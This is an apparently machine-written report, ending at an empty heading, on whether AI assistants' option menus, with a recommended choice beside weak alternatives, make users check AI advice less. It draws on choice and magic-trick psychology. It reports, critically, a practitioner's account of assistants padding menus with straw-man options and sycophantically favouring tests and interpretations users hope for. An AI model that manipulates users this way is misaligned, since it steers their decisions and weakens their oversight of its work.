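# Illusion of control and choice framing in human reliance on AI recommendations

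## The claim: a recommended option, weak alternatives and a feeling of control

AI assistants that carry out long tasks, such as writing software or analysing data, regularly stop to ask their users for a decision. They often present a short list of options, and often recommend one. Choice framing here means how the assistant composes and words that list. An illusion of control is, loosely, a feeling of having more control over an outcome than one does. Critics worry that the framing creates this illusion, so that users feel they made a decision the assistant had in effect already made, and check its recommendation less than they should.

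A biologist, for example, has a single-cell dataset, a table of how active each gene is in each of several thousand cells. She asks an AI assistant how to label the cells by type, such as neurons or immune cells. The assistant recommends comparing them with a list of marker genes (genes whose activity is typical of one cell type), and it writes the list itself. It also offers two alternatives. She could name each cell after its most active gene, which will often be a gene that nearly every cell uses, or she could label all the cells by hand. The assistant omits the standard method, which is to use software to match the cells against a reference atlas, a large collection of cells that specialists have already labelled. She sees that the recommendation is plainly the best of the three options and presses Enter to accept it.

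She is right about the three options. Marker genes are a respectable tool. The problems are the list, which came from a model's memory, and the method she was never shown.

The biologist's menu is an illustration that combines two observations from a bioinformatics practitioner who uses coding agents in research, and its two bad alternatives are invented. The practitioner describes models that write marker lists from memory when the standard approach is to use a reference atlas. The practitioner also complains that assistants contrast each recommended option with straw men, which gives the user an illusion of control.

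The practitioner says two other things also steer the researcher. Models use specialist vocabulary fluently, and people mistake this for expertise, much as they would trust a doctor who says "tachycardia" over one who says "a fast heartbeat". Models are also subtly sycophantic, favouring tests that are likely to give the result the user hopes for and interpreting the results favourably. This account rests on one person's experience, with no count of menus and no comparison group. The claim about weak alternatives is precise enough to test, but the other two effects complicate the test. For example, a biologist who accepts the marker list because the assistant sounds like a specialist would have accepted it without any alternatives.

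### The argument in four premises

In this report, a menu is the set of options an assistant gives a user for one decision, and the recommended option is the one the assistant marks or describes as its preference. A weak alternative, or straw man, is an option on the menu that a competent adviser would not seriously defend. The assistant ranks every alternative below its recommendation, but an alternative with real advantages is not a straw man.

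Choice architecture covers how someone selects, orders, labels and describes options before another person chooses. In the cell-labelling case the selection did the most damage, because comparing the three listed options carefully would not have led the biologist to the fourth, the atlas. A person makes a considered choice when she first compares the serious options on reasons she could state. The biologist could state reasons for preferring the marker list to its two rivals, but she never compared it with the atlas, which was also a serious option, so her choice was not a considered one.

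The argument then runs as follows.

1. Assistants present a preferred option among weaker ones.
2. Picking from such a menu feels like a considered choice.
3. The weak alternatives and the label "recommended" pull people towards the recommended option.
4. The feeling of having chosen reduces checking.

Therefore people accept wrong suggestions that they would otherwise have caught.

Offering a recommended option alongside weak alternatives could increase reliance on AI in two ways, either of which could happen without the other. The weak alternatives may make the recommended option look better than it would alone, so that more people take it, regardless of how they feel about having chosen. The act of choosing may also leave people satisfied that they have done their part, so that they stop looking for mistakes. If designers offered better alternatives, the comparison would be fairer, but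 people might remain just as satisfied that they had done their part, or become even more so.

Showing that assistants present their preferred option alongside deliberately weak alternatives would require collecting menus of options from real sessions and giving them to specialists who do not know which option the assistant preferred. The specialists would mark each option they would be willing to defend and note any serious option that was missing. Without a measure of how often the alternatives are weak, striking examples are little evidence, since people remember absurd menus more readily than sensible ones.

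The claim that picking from a menu feels like a considered choice is about experience, so a questionnaire can test it. Researchers could have one group pick from the biologist's menu and another say yes or no to the marker list alone, then ask both groups how far the decision was their own and what reasons they had for it. A strong sense of authorship (the feeling that an outcome came from one's own choice) would fit the worry if people gave thin reasons for their decision, and count against it if they gave good ones. Neither result would show an illusion of control in the strict sense, which is the false belief that one's own action makes a good outcome more likely.

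Testing what draws people to the recommended option requires random assignment, with that option worded identically for everyone. Some people would see it beside weak alternatives, some beside strong ones and some alone, and half of each group would see it labelled "recommended". Real menus tend to combine the label with weak alternatives, so researchers could not determine from ordinary use which of the two influenced people's choices.

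A test has to measure what people do to check a recommendation, such as whether the biologist opens the gene list, looks up a few of the genes, or runs a second method on a few hundred cells. Her stated trust in the assistant is a poor substitute. The causal claim is also the most demanding in the argument, because the feeling of having chosen must itself cause people to check less. They may instead check less because they are tired, because the assistant sounds expert, or because of automation bias, the tendency to favour automated output and discount evidence against it. An experiment would come closer to isolating the effect of the feeling if it compared people who chose the marker list with people who received the same list without a choice.

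The conclusion is specifically about wrong suggestions. Reliance means acting on AI advice, and overreliance means acting on it when it is wrong. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an assistant's recommended option is wrong in 10 of every 100 decisions. Suppose also that adding weak alternatives raises acceptance of wrong recommendations from 60 to 70 per cent, and of right ones from 80 to 90 per cent. Users would then accept one more wrong recommendation per 100 decisions and nine more right ones. Whether that is a bad trade depends on how much harm a mislabelled dataset does compared with passing over sound advice. A study that reports only overall acceptance would not show this trade-off. In the useful experiments, researchers plant known errors among the recommendations and count how many people catch them, once with the full menu and once with the recommendation alone, which shows how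 many would otherwise have caught them.

### How current assistants ask

Developers publish many of the formats and instructions behind their products' menus, so we can begin to check the premise about what assistants present. These documents cover coding agents, which scientists also use to analyze data.

In most of these products, the model writes all the options. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers building on Claude, describes a tool that Claude calls when a task has several valid approaches. Claude writes the questions and options, and the developer's application displays them and returns the user's answer. Anthropic currently allows one to four questions at a time, with two to four options each, and advises developers to add an "Other" choice for free text because the prepared options will not always cover what users want. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line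 agent, has a similar tool that also takes up to four questions. *Ask User Tool*, Google's documentation for it, says that questions are multiple-choice unless the model specifies another type. GitHub (2026) introduced a similar tool in the command-line version of Copilot to confirm assumptions and get the user's input on design decisions. The same model that already favors one answer therefore also writes the alternatives to it. Those alternatives are not necessarily weak, but nobody else has looked at them before the user does.

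Several developers have the model mark the option it recommends. *Feat: request user input tool* (Rao, 19 January 2026) added a question tool to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with an accompanying format that tells the model to put the recommended option first and end its label with "(Recommended)". The AI agent OpenClaw has the same rule (OpenClaw, *Ask user*). *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (Microsoft, 2026), the release notes for the code editor Visual Studio Code, announced an experimental question tool with "recommended answers highlighted for quick decisions". Microsoft moved the tool into the core of the editor in the next release, *February 2026 (version 1.110)*. Codex has also kept its question tool, and *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) describes recent adjustments to how GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, uses it.

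The practice is less uniform at Anthropic and Google. In Anthropic's sample menu, which is about how to format some output, each option has a label and a description, but none is marked as preferred. A model can still put a recommendation into the text, and *Clarifying Questions (AskUserQuestion tool) in Claude Code*, a lesson by the outside training company Builder Methods, describes Claude Code's menus as carrying recommendations. In Google's guide *Plan Mode*, Gemini CLI presents different ways of implementing a task and waits for the user's agreement, but the guide doesn't mention labelling one as recommended. Another version of the guide, *Plan Mode (experimental)*, comes with a package that appears to be an offshoot of Gemini CLI. In that version, the agent proposes alternative approaches together with a recommended solution.

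These documents support half of the premise. They show that presenting a recommended option among others is a standard format, and that some products instruct the model to use it, but they don't establish whether the other options are weak. One rule in the Codex format of January 2026 could encourage padding. A question may have no options, but if the model lists any, it must list at least two, and they must be mutually exclusive. A model that finds only one sound approach must therefore add another option if it is to offer a choice. The format requires a short sentence on each option's impact or trade-off, but doesn't require the option to be defensible.

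Such a requirement can go in the surrounding instructions instead, which OpenAI has rewritten several times. An early version, OpenAI's *prompt (#9777)*, required the model to ask for a preference when there were several reasonable approaches with meaningful trade-offs. If the model obeys, this excludes menus with only one reasonable option. Another early revision, OpenAI's *plan mode*, handled approval of a plan summary differently, giving the user only one listed option, "Approve", and a way to request changes in free text. A biologist who saw the marker list presented like that would at least have known that she was approving a proposal without comparing it with any alternative.

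Accepting the recommended option takes very little effort in these interfaces. OpenAI's *Refine request_user_input TUI interactions and option UX (#10025)* (2026) highlighted the hint in Codex that Enter submits the answer. If the user reaches the end with questions still open, a confirmation dialog appears with proceeding as the default. In its planning instructions from the same period, OpenAI told the model to treat a skipped answer as consent to the recommended path. In OpenClaw, a question can expire after a set time between 30 seconds and an hour, and the agent then proceeds on its own best judgment. These defaults are sensible for a busy user, but a record of "accepted" recommendations would mix deliberate choices with unconsidered keypresses and unanswered questions, so it would be weak evidence of what people thought.

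The user may also see less of the reasoning than the model had. Codex's January format limits an option's label to five words and its description to one short sentence. Models also shorten the text themselves. In *Structured Input Showdown*, a practitioner's comparison of coding tools, jianliao supplied exact question texts and long option descriptions, which Claude Code abbreviated and Codex often cut to keywords. This is one person's benchmark and product behaviour changes quickly, but the lost detail affects whether the user can consider the choice. The label "Marker genes (Recommended)" fits the five-word limit, but that limit leaves no room to explain that the list comes from memory and that specialists would use an atlas.

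Developers see these questions as a gain in user control, and they have a case. In *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, Google contrasts offering options with guessing what the user wants. GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, goes further, arguing that extended questioning before any code exists helps people understand their task and explore possible directions. Even the poor menu gave the biologist more to object to than an assistant that silently picked the marker list would have.

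The case is strongest where the user knows the answer better than the model does. Anthropic's examples include which database to use for a new project and whether the output should be a brief overview or a full explanation, and OpenClaw tells its agent to ask only when the decision belongs to the user. On such questions, a person can compare two option labels and know which one she wants. How to label cells is a different sort of question, even though the menu looks the same, because a specialist could say that one answer is better supported than another and the biologist may have no way to tell.

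## Illusion of control: believing in better odds, or feeling like the author of a choice

The second premise of the argument is that picking from a menu feels like a considered choice. Critics of these menus speak of an illusion of control, a phrase that can refer to three different mistakes. A user may believe that a good result is more likely because she picked the option herself, which is the illusion of control in the strict sense. She may feel like the author of a result that she would have got whatever she chose. Or she may feel that she has made a considered choice when she has barely looked at the options.

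People can make one of these mistakes without the others. A woman who plays her children's birthdays in a lottery may think the numbers are lucky without believing she compared them with others. The mistakes would also discourage checking in different ways. Someone who believes in better odds expects fewer errors, someone who feels like the author of a result may be reluctant to find fault with it, and someone who thinks she has already compared the options sees nothing left to check. Critics of AI menus mostly seem to mean this last mistake, although psychologists have used "illusion of control" mainly for the belief in better odds.

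### Better odds

A 1975 paper by the psychologist Ellen Langer made the phrase "illusion of control" famous. In her lottery experiment, some people chose their own ticket and others were given one, though every ticket had the same chance of winning. The experimenter then offered to buy the tickets back. According to Monson, James and colleagues (2024) in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, people who had chosen their ticket were twice as likely to refuse and asked for more money, an average of $8.67 compared with $1.96 for an assigned ticket. The usual interpretation, which entered the textbooks, is that choosing made people feel more likely to win.

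An asking price is only indirect evidence of what people believe about their chances. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski et al., 2021) gives two other reasons why the choosers might have asked for more. The tickets showed football players, letters or symbols, so the choosers may have liked the ones they picked. They may also have feared they would regret selling a ticket they had picked if it then won. Either would raise the asking price even if the choosers didn't think their odds were any better.

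Other researchers had already failed to find the effect. In 1995, Kühberger and three colleagues reported four experiments that failed to reproduce Langer's result or a similar one. In *Click‘n’Roll*, Filippin and Crosetto (2016) paid people according to how their lotteries turned out. They tested separately whether control over the choice of lottery, or over the process that settles it, would make people overconfident. They found no such effect from either kind of control, in people's choices or in their beliefs about winning.

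Klusowski et al. ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people, most of them online, and registered their plans in advance. In one, people either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random, and won 20 cents if the computer drew one of them. Choosers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and the others rated theirs at 5.45. In another, people could bet up to 50 cents on a single number, and those who chose the number and those who were given it both bet 21 cents on average. Choosing also made no difference on a roulette wheel, when nobody could know the odds, or when people predicted how much they would enjoy a chocolate from an identical-looking set. Another 152 people could either pick a chocolate or take a random one, and 69 per cent took the random one.

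Null results like these sometimes mean only that the measure is too insensitive to detect an effect. To test this, the researchers gave some people numbers whose chances of winning rose from 10 per cent for number one to 60 per cent for number six. In that group, people who chose their number bet 25 cents and the others bet 20. When every number had the same 35 per cent chance, both choosers and non-choosers bet 18 cents. The pattern was similar with chocolates. Choice raised people's expected enjoyment from 6.04 to 7.84 out of nine when labels showed the flavours, but had no reliable effect when the chocolates had no labels. The measures could therefore detect an effect of choice when choosing helped.

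One measure did seem to show the illusion. People saw two, three or four identical boxes, one of which held a dollar, and estimated the chance that the dollar was in their own box. In the first experiment with three boxes, people who had chosen their box put this chance at 35.6 per cent on average, and those who had not put it at 32.1 per cent. The difference was in the same direction in all four experiments of this type. Most people in both groups gave the correct answer, so the difference came from a minority.

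Klusowski et al. argue that such a difference can arise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose one person in five believes the middle of three boxes has a 50 per cent chance and the other two have 25 per cent each, while everyone else gives each box a third (the numbers are made up). If people can choose, the believers all take the middle box, and the average estimate among choosers is 0.8 × 33.3 + 0.2 × 50, or about 36.7 per cent. If the experimenter hands out boxes at random, only a third of the believers get the middle one, and the average is 33.3 per cent. The gap arises because the believers chose according to a belief they already held, even though it looks like an effect of choosing.

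To separate the two explanations, the researchers looked at each person's favourite, the box she gave the highest chance, whether or not it was hers. If choosing creates an illusion, people should give their favourites a higher chance after choosing than before. The researchers told everyone that the boxes had equal chances, then collected estimates from one group before they had a box, from another after they chose one and from a third after they were given one. In the first of two such experiments, the average estimate for the favourite was 39.9 per cent before any selection, 38.4 per cent after choosing and 39.7 per cent after assignment. Even before any selection, a third of the people asked gave the boxes unequal chances. In the second experiment, estimates for the favourite also did not rise after choosing.

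Monson and colleagues repeated that second experiment with 3,064 people. They counted people as irrational if they gave a box a chance below 33 or above 34 per cent. The share who did so was 22.0 per cent after choosing, 22.2 per cent after assignment and 20.7 per cent before either. The Bayes factor was 50, meaning the data were 50 times more probable if choosing and assignment had the same effect than if they differed. Superstition, especially belief in things like fate and horoscopes, predicted irrational answers much better than choosing did, and so did the severity of people's gambling problems.

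These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that choosing, by itself, makes people overestimate their odds, but they are less informative about other causes. Klusowski et al. leave open whether competition, familiarity or active involvement could produce an illusion, and Monson and colleagues note that their task took a single decision and very little effort. Someone who has worked with a coding agent all afternoon is far more involved than someone who clicks on a box, and may be overconfident about the result. But that overconfidence would come from the work, and adding a menu of options would not necessarily increase it.

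AI menus also differ from lotteries because their options are usually not equally good, so a user can be right to believe that choosing improves her odds. Suppose the recommended method gives a right answer in 80 of 100 cases and the two alternatives in 40 and 30. A user who recognises the best method does much better than someone who picks at random, who would be right in 50 cases on average. But she does no better than if the assistant had used its preferred method without asking. She could still overestimate her own contribution if she compared her result with the poor alternatives and forgot that the assistant had supplied them. Collins (2016), in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, points out that people with no control at all can err only by overestimating it. A user with partial control can also underestimate it, so researchers would have to measure her error rather than assume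 its direction.

### Authorship without influence

Magicians have studied the sense of authorship because many of their tricks depend on a force, a method of making a spectator end up with a particular card while feeling that she chose it. Some forces steer her choice, while others let her choose freely but make the choice irrelevant, much like a placebo control (a button that isn't connected to anything).

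Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *The apparent action causation*, tested the Criss-Cross force, a card trick in which the spectator's choice of where to cut the deck has no effect on the card she gets. The spectator lifts off as many cards as she likes and puts them down next to the rest. The magician lays the rest crosswise on top of her pile and asks her a question to distract her. He then lifts the upper pile away and tells her to take "her" card from the top of the pile beneath. This is the card that was on top of the deck at the start.

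In their first experiment, Pailhès and Kuhn did this with 30 people in a university café. For another 30, they stacked the piles the other way round, so those people got the card they had really cut to. Before looking at the card, everyone rated how much control they had had over it, from 0 to 100. Only two of the 30 people given the forced card realised that the experimenter had forced it. Felt control did not differ detectably between the groups, and a Bayes factor of 3.79 gave moderate evidence for no difference. But the estimate was compatible with a difference of almost half a standard deviation in either direction, which would be large enough to matter.

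The average rating was also only 46.8, so participants did not feel firmly in charge. In the debriefings, they said that they couldn't see the face of the card, or that the experimenter had told them which one to take. The experiment supports the narrower claim that people felt about as much control when they had none as when they had some.

Magicians believe the trick works because of the pause and the distracting question. In a second experiment, with 90 people, Pailhès and Kuhn removed the question for one group and both the question and the pause for another. Only four people saw through the force, and they were spread across the three groups. In a third experiment, the researchers numbered the backs of the cards so that anyone could see they had taken the original top card. Only five of the 30 people who saw the Criss-Cross version noticed. In another version, the experimenter didn't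 cross the piles and just pointed at the original top card after the cut, and more than half of the people still missed it. When asked, they typically said they had expected to get the card they cut to and had paid no attention to the numbers.

People who saw through the trick in this third experiment reported less control than those who did not, which suggests that the ratings depended on what people believed about the procedure. Those who missed the trick had assumed that the cut determined the card, as it usually does, and so felt a sense of authorship.

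Forces that steer the choice more closely resemble a menu with a recommended option. Shalom, de Sousa Serro and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose?*, had a professional magician perform two such forces for 31 people. In the first, he riffled through the deck and showed one card slightly longer than the others. In the second, he held out the deck and timed his movements so that the card he wanted reached people's fingers as they picked. The first force worked on 14 people and the second on 17. On a scale from 0 (free) to 1 (forced), people rated their choice 0.14 when a force worked and 0.11 when it failed, a difference well within chance.

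The same researchers then showed 20 people videos of a magician riffling a deck. People picked the card that stayed longest in view in about 21 per cent of trials, roughly ten times as often as chance would predict. In the laboratory, they did feel somewhat more forced when they took the favoured cards. Varying the viewing time between 120 and 200 milliseconds changed people's choices a great deal but not how free they felt. Above 200 milliseconds, people tended to notice the influence. If menus work similarly, moderately weak alternatives could steer users without their noticing, while absurd ones might put them on guard. Card experiments cannot show where that boundary lies for choices among data analysis methods.

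### When the magician reinterprets the choice

In the Equivoque, also known as the magician's choice, the spectator makes a series of real selections and the magician decides afterwards what each one means. Suppose four cards are on the table and the magician wants her to end up with the third. He asks her to touch two. If the third card is among them, he keeps those two and removes the others. If it isn't, he removes the two she touched. He then asks her to touch one of the remaining pair and again keeps or removes it as needed. The word "touch" is useful because it doesn't commit him to keeping or removing the cards she picks.

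Pailhès, Kumari and Kuhn, in *The Magician’s Choice*, tested this in three experiments. In the first, they analysed the answers of 97 people, none of whom worked out what had happened. On a scale from 0 to 100, these people rated the impact of their choices on the final card at 53.1 on average. Whether the experimenter had treated both touches alike, or had kept the cards after one and removed them after the other, made no detectable difference to this rating. In the second, 50 people went through the procedure three times in a row, always ending with the card in the same position. Their sense of impact did not fall, though they felt less free with each repetition.

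The third experiment is more useful for thinking about menus because it had a comparison group. The researchers replaced the cards with four holiday destinations and always forced Paris. One group went through the Equivoque. The other group heard at the start that they would get Paris, but still touched two destinations and then one. Both groups made the same movements and got the same result. The Equivoque group rated their impact at 61.8, compared with 44.3 for the group told in advance, and agreed more strongly that they had chosen the destination.

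This is probably the best evidence here that an apparent choice can strengthen a sense of authorship when the outcome stays the same. But the experiment differs considerably from a comparison between an AI menu and a single recommendation that the user has to approve. A rating of 44.3 is high for people whose touching had no effect, so the scale evidently measures more than beliefs about cause and effect. Eleven of the 44 people in the open group had forgotten that the experimenter had promised them Paris and were astonished by a written prediction that they would choose it.

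People were also somewhat sensitive to inconsistent handling when the options meant something to them. In the Equivoque group, agreement with having chosen the destination averaged 74.7 among people whose touches the experimenter had treated consistently and 44.9 among those whose touches had been treated inconsistently. Some people in the consistent group had touched Paris both times and may really have wanted it, which could explain part of the gap.

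The researchers also expected people to like Paris more if they felt they had chosen it, but they found no such effect. The Equivoque group rated Paris at 67.9 and the open group at 71.6. The procedure increased people's sense of authorship without making them like Paris more, which suggests that people who feel they chose an AI's recommendation won't automatically become attached to it and defend it. However, holiday destinations are a matter of taste, and most people know what they think of Paris. They might be easier to sway on an analysis method they had just encountered.

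### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) at Lund University changed the outcome after people had chosen. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed the swap at the time in 46 of 354 such trials (13 per cent), or at most 26 per cent when anything they mentioned later is included. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

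The explanations people gave are more relevant here than their failure to notice the swaps. Some people justified their choice by citing features found only in the face they had not chosen. Raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped found the explanations for those photographs as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest.

The effect extends beyond faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, switched jams and teas that people had just picked as their favourites. People detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even for pairs as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists replications that include moral decisions. In a 2013 Swedish election survey described in Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*, researchers secretly reversed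 people's answers to political questions, and 92 per cent of participants accepted and endorsed the altered answers.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, question whether people are really blind to the switch. They point out that the earlier experiments relied on people to speak up, and that people may notice a swap but keep quiet because they might be embarrassed or think they pressed the wrong key. The researchers measured the pupils of 64 people in two experiments, because pupils widen with surprise. Pupils widened on the swapped trials whether or not the person reported anything, and many people later identified swaps that they had let pass. How often people caught a swap also depended strongly on how different the pictures were.

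Grassi and colleagues regard this as conclusive evidence that people detect swaps without reporting them. It seems to be good evidence that the 13 per cent from 2005 underestimates what people notice. A widened pupil is weaker evidence that someone knew what had changed, and people tried to identify the swaps only after the researchers had explained the manipulation, so hindsight could have helped them. Grassi and colleagues also used a computer screen and more swaps per person, whereas the original experiments used real photographs and sleight of hand.

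Whether people were fooled or noticed the deception and went along with it, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. In research on menus, good reasons on a questionnaire are therefore weaker evidence of a considered choice than they seem. The user may have only just thought of them, possibly with help from the assistant's description of the option. Researchers would learn more by asking users before they choose what would count for and against each option, or by checking whether the reasons match anything the user had looked at.

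### The feeling of having compared the options

None of these experiments directly tested whether a user who picks from a menu overestimates how well she has considered it. The lottery experiments measured beliefs about winning, and a lottery with identical tickets can't test this because there is nothing to compare. The card experiments measured freedom, control and impact. Johansson and colleagues came closer by collecting people's reasons, but they didn't ask how carefully people thought they had compared the two faces.

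To measure this mistake, we need to know both how thoroughly someone thinks she compared the options and how thoroughly she actually did. Suppose two users both rate the thoroughness of their comparison at 80 out of 100. One can name the main drawback of each option and say what would have changed her mind, while the other remembers only which option was labeled "recommended". Only the second is under an illusion, but both would score the same on a questionnaire about feelings. Asking whether the choice felt like her own doesn't measure the mistake either, because a user can choose freely and know that she chose at random.

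A user can also compare the listed options well but overestimate how complete the comparison is, as the biologist would if she assumed that her menu included every serious method. Weak alternatives could encourage this mistake because they make one option look plainly best, and nothing in the comparison suggests that a better one is missing. This is a plausible hypothesis about why choosing from a poor menu might feel like making a good decision. Researchers could test it by leaving the standard method off half the menus and asking specialists and novices how complete their comparison was. If the hypothesis is right, the omission should lower the specialists' ratings but not change the novices'.

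Participants' explanations in the card experiments fit this prediction. When Pailhès and colleagues asked people why they had not felt more control in the Equivoque, they typically answered that there had been only four cards on the table. They knew that a deck has 52 cards, so they could see how much the experimenter had already decided for them, even though they missed the trick. A novice shown three methods of analysis may not know whether those are all the methods or only a few of many.

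### How far the comparison with AI menus holds

The Criss-Cross force and the Equivoque are poor models of an ordinary menu in one important respect, because a user's choice from a menu changes the outcome. If an assistant recommends option A and the user picks option B, a working assistant will do B, so her sense of authorship is accurate. A user who picks A after a moment's thought is also the author of that decision in a meaningful sense, even if nine out of ten people would have picked A, because she could have had something else. Evidence that menus make people feel like authors would therefore not show that the menus deceive them.

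Forces that steer the choice are more like menus, since around half the people in the live performances chose a different card and received it. But the magician's influence is hidden, while an assistant's "Recommended" label is visible to the user. People may discount influence they can see, or follow it because they take it for advice. The experiments with hidden influence can't show which. They do show that feeling free is a poor test of whether something influenced a choice, so a researcher would learn little about why a user picked A from her report that she felt free to pick B.

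Choice blindness would more closely resemble a different fault, in which an assistant does something other than what the user selected and she doesn't notice. She might miss the change particularly if she knows the assistant's work only from the summary it writes. This failure to carry out her choice could happen even if the options offered were excellent.

The comparison with magic holds best in the limits on what the user can choose. She can have A, B or C, but the assistant chose those three before she saw the question, much as the magician chose which four cards to lay on the table. A free-text field helps her only if she already knows which method is missing. She may correctly feel that the choice among the three was hers, but she could not tell from that feeling whether the list left out the option she needed.

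## How weaker alternatives pull people towards the recommended option

Weak alternatives could steer people regardless of how they felt about choosing, either by making the recommended option look better by comparison or by taking the place of better options that should have been offered. There is little direct evidence on how often alternatives are weak.

### How weak the alternatives are

To count straw men, researchers need a definition that different people can apply in the same way. They could borrow one from *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), which is about the wording of papers on natural language processing. Its coding guide asks readers to look at a sentence in which a paper's authors prefer one thing "rather than" another and decide whether the rejected alternative is a straw man, one that no competent author would defend. Picking answers at random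 and tuning a system on its test data both count as straw men, but an existing method or a common default does not. Readers can answer that they are unsure, and they must ignore whether the sentence annoys them.

That last rule would also matter for menus, since the complaints about them come from irritated users. By this definition, naming each cell after its most active gene is a straw man. Labelling thousands of cells by hand is harder to classify. It would take the biologist far too long, but specialists had to label the cells in the atlas before anyone could match new data against it.

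Language models can write serious alternatives when asked. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), people and GPT-5 each wrote new options for moral dilemmas that already had two responses. Human judges picked a new option 60.4 per cent of the time when people had written it and 62.2 per cent of the time when GPT-5 had. But one of the prompts required the model's option to be realistic, actionable and ethically defensible, and the Codex format of January 2026 had no such requirement. Models may therefore write weaker alternatives during a coding session than GPT-5 did in this experiment.

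When GPT-5 was the judge in the same experiment, it picked new options by GPT-5 90.2 per cent of the time and new options by people only 45.1 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a similar gap, at 87.4 and 47.6 per cent. Grading the alternatives on AI menus with a language model might therefore give much more flattering results than having human specialists grade them.

A model can also list only sound options and still leave out the best one. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (2023), models had to list up to five valid answers to problems that had several. The answers they listed were mostly valid, but they missed many others. They found more when the prompt included more examples. These models are now several generations old, so the result is only weak evidence about current ones, but the failure resembles the gap in the biologist's menu. AI systems that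 analyse data also tend to use a narrow range of methods, which may leave them with few serious alternatives to offer.

None of these studies measured how often assistants add weak alternatives alongside their preferred option in the menus they write unprompted during real work. The claim that they do so is plausible, but it rests on practitioners' reports and on formats that make padding possible. The true rate could be one menu in three or one in fifty.

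### The decoy effect

The best-known reason to expect weak alternatives to matter is the decoy effect, which Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported in 1982. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. A decoy is an option that one rival dominates and another does not, and adding it can make the dominating rival more popular. According to *Impact of the Decoy Effect on Algorithm Aversion* (Lorenz, 2022), Huber and his colleagues had 150 students choose between cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, films and televisions.

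Suppose an assistant offers two methods of analysis and scores each out of ten for accuracy and speed. Method A scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for speed, and method B scores 4 for accuracy and 8 for speed. The assistant then adds method D, which scores 7 for accuracy and 3 for speed. D is a decoy that favours A, because A beats D on both attributes, while B is faster than D but less accurate.

Adding D gives a user with settled priorities no reason to change her choice. Suppose she gives accuracy a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and speed a weight of 1 − w. A then scores 8w + 4(1 − w), or 4 + 4w, while B scores 8 − 4w and D scores 3 + 4w. She prefers A if w is above one half and B if it is below. D always scores one point less than A, so she never picks it, and its presence doesn't change how A compares with B.

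Suppose that 50 of 100 users pick A from the menu of two, and that 60 pick A once D is added. This would violate regularity, the condition that adding an option to a menu cannot raise the probability that people choose one already on it (P(A from {A, B, D}) ≤ P(A from {A, B})). Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues (2022) note in *No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options* that no random utility model allows such a violation. In these models, people's tastes may vary, but each person takes whichever option she values most at the time, so adding D can draw people away from A or B but cannot move anyone from B to A.

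Psychologists have several explanations for why people might switch anyway. One is that people judge differences against the range of values in front of them. Without D, the speeds run from 4 to 8, so A trails B by the whole range. Adding D extends the range down to 3, so A trails B by only four fifths of it. The accuracy scores still run from 4 to 8, so A's lead in accuracy is unchanged, and someone who had seen A and B as tied would now lean towards A. Another explanation is that D gives people an easy reason to choose A. They may struggle to say whether accuracy matters more than speed, but they can see at once that A beats D.

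### A menu with no serious competitor

The biologist's menu has no option like B. She sees A, which the assistant recommends, beside D and a still worse method, E, which scores 6 and 2. If she has to accept a method, she takes A, whether it is listed with D and E or alone. The menu has no serious competitor to A from which the weak alternatives could draw choices.

The weaker alternatives, D and E, can only increase acceptance of the recommended option, A, by drawing people away from other responses, such as rejecting the whole menu, asking for other methods or taking an hour to read about the problem. Researchers who study shopping call these responses deferral. If N stands for "none of these", regularity requires that P(A from {A, D, E, N}) ≤ P(A from {A, N}). A straw-man menu steers people in the same sense as a decoy if more of them accept A when it appears with D and E than when it is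 offered alone.

The most relevant finding is single-option aversion. Mochon's *Single-Option Aversion* (2013) found in a series of laboratory studies that people want to search more when they see only one option. As a result, they can choose a product more often when it appears beside competing products, which would violate regularity if we count further searching as an option. The information in the added products did not seem to explain the effect. *Why are consumers less likely to buy a product* (2013), a University of Chicago press release about the research, gives the example of a shopper who is willing to buy a Sony DVD player when another model is also available but not when the Sony is the only one. People who had first seen a single option were also more likely to keep searching after other options appeared.

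If this carries over to AI assistants, the biologist would want to look for other options after seeing a single recommendation, but adding two poor alternatives might be enough to remove that urge. She would stop searching without having learned anything useful about the alternatives. This worry is more specific than the general complaint that menus create an illusion of control, and researchers can test it by counting how often people ask for more options.

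Mochon's result may not fully apply to AI recommendations. His shoppers saw competing products that someone might reasonably buy, and an absurd alternative may do less to satisfy the wish for a comparison. People also expect a shop to stock several DVD players, but they often want only one answer from an assistant. The result would also benefit from a direct replication, because large replications have cast doubt on a related finding about deferral. In 1992, Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir reported that people put off choosing more often when two options presented a difficult trade-off than when there was one option or when one option dominated the other. If that pattern holds, people would decide sooner when a recommendation is listed beside clearly worse options than when an honest menu gives them a hard trade-off.

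Decoys may also affect whether people choose at all. Hedgcock, Rao and Chen (2016), in *Choosing to Choose*, described research on this question as scarce. In their model, people judge options against reference points, which decoys and earlier decisions can change. Four experiments supported the model's predictions. The effect of earlier decisions may matter for coding agents, since a user often answers several menus in a row.

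Straw-man alternatives are also not always dominated, because some beat the recommended option on an attribute that hardly matters. For example, naming each cell after its most active gene is quicker than the recommended check against a list of marker genes, but the labels would be close to useless. Experiments with dominated options provide little evidence about how alternatives like this affect people's choices.

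### Steering a rational user

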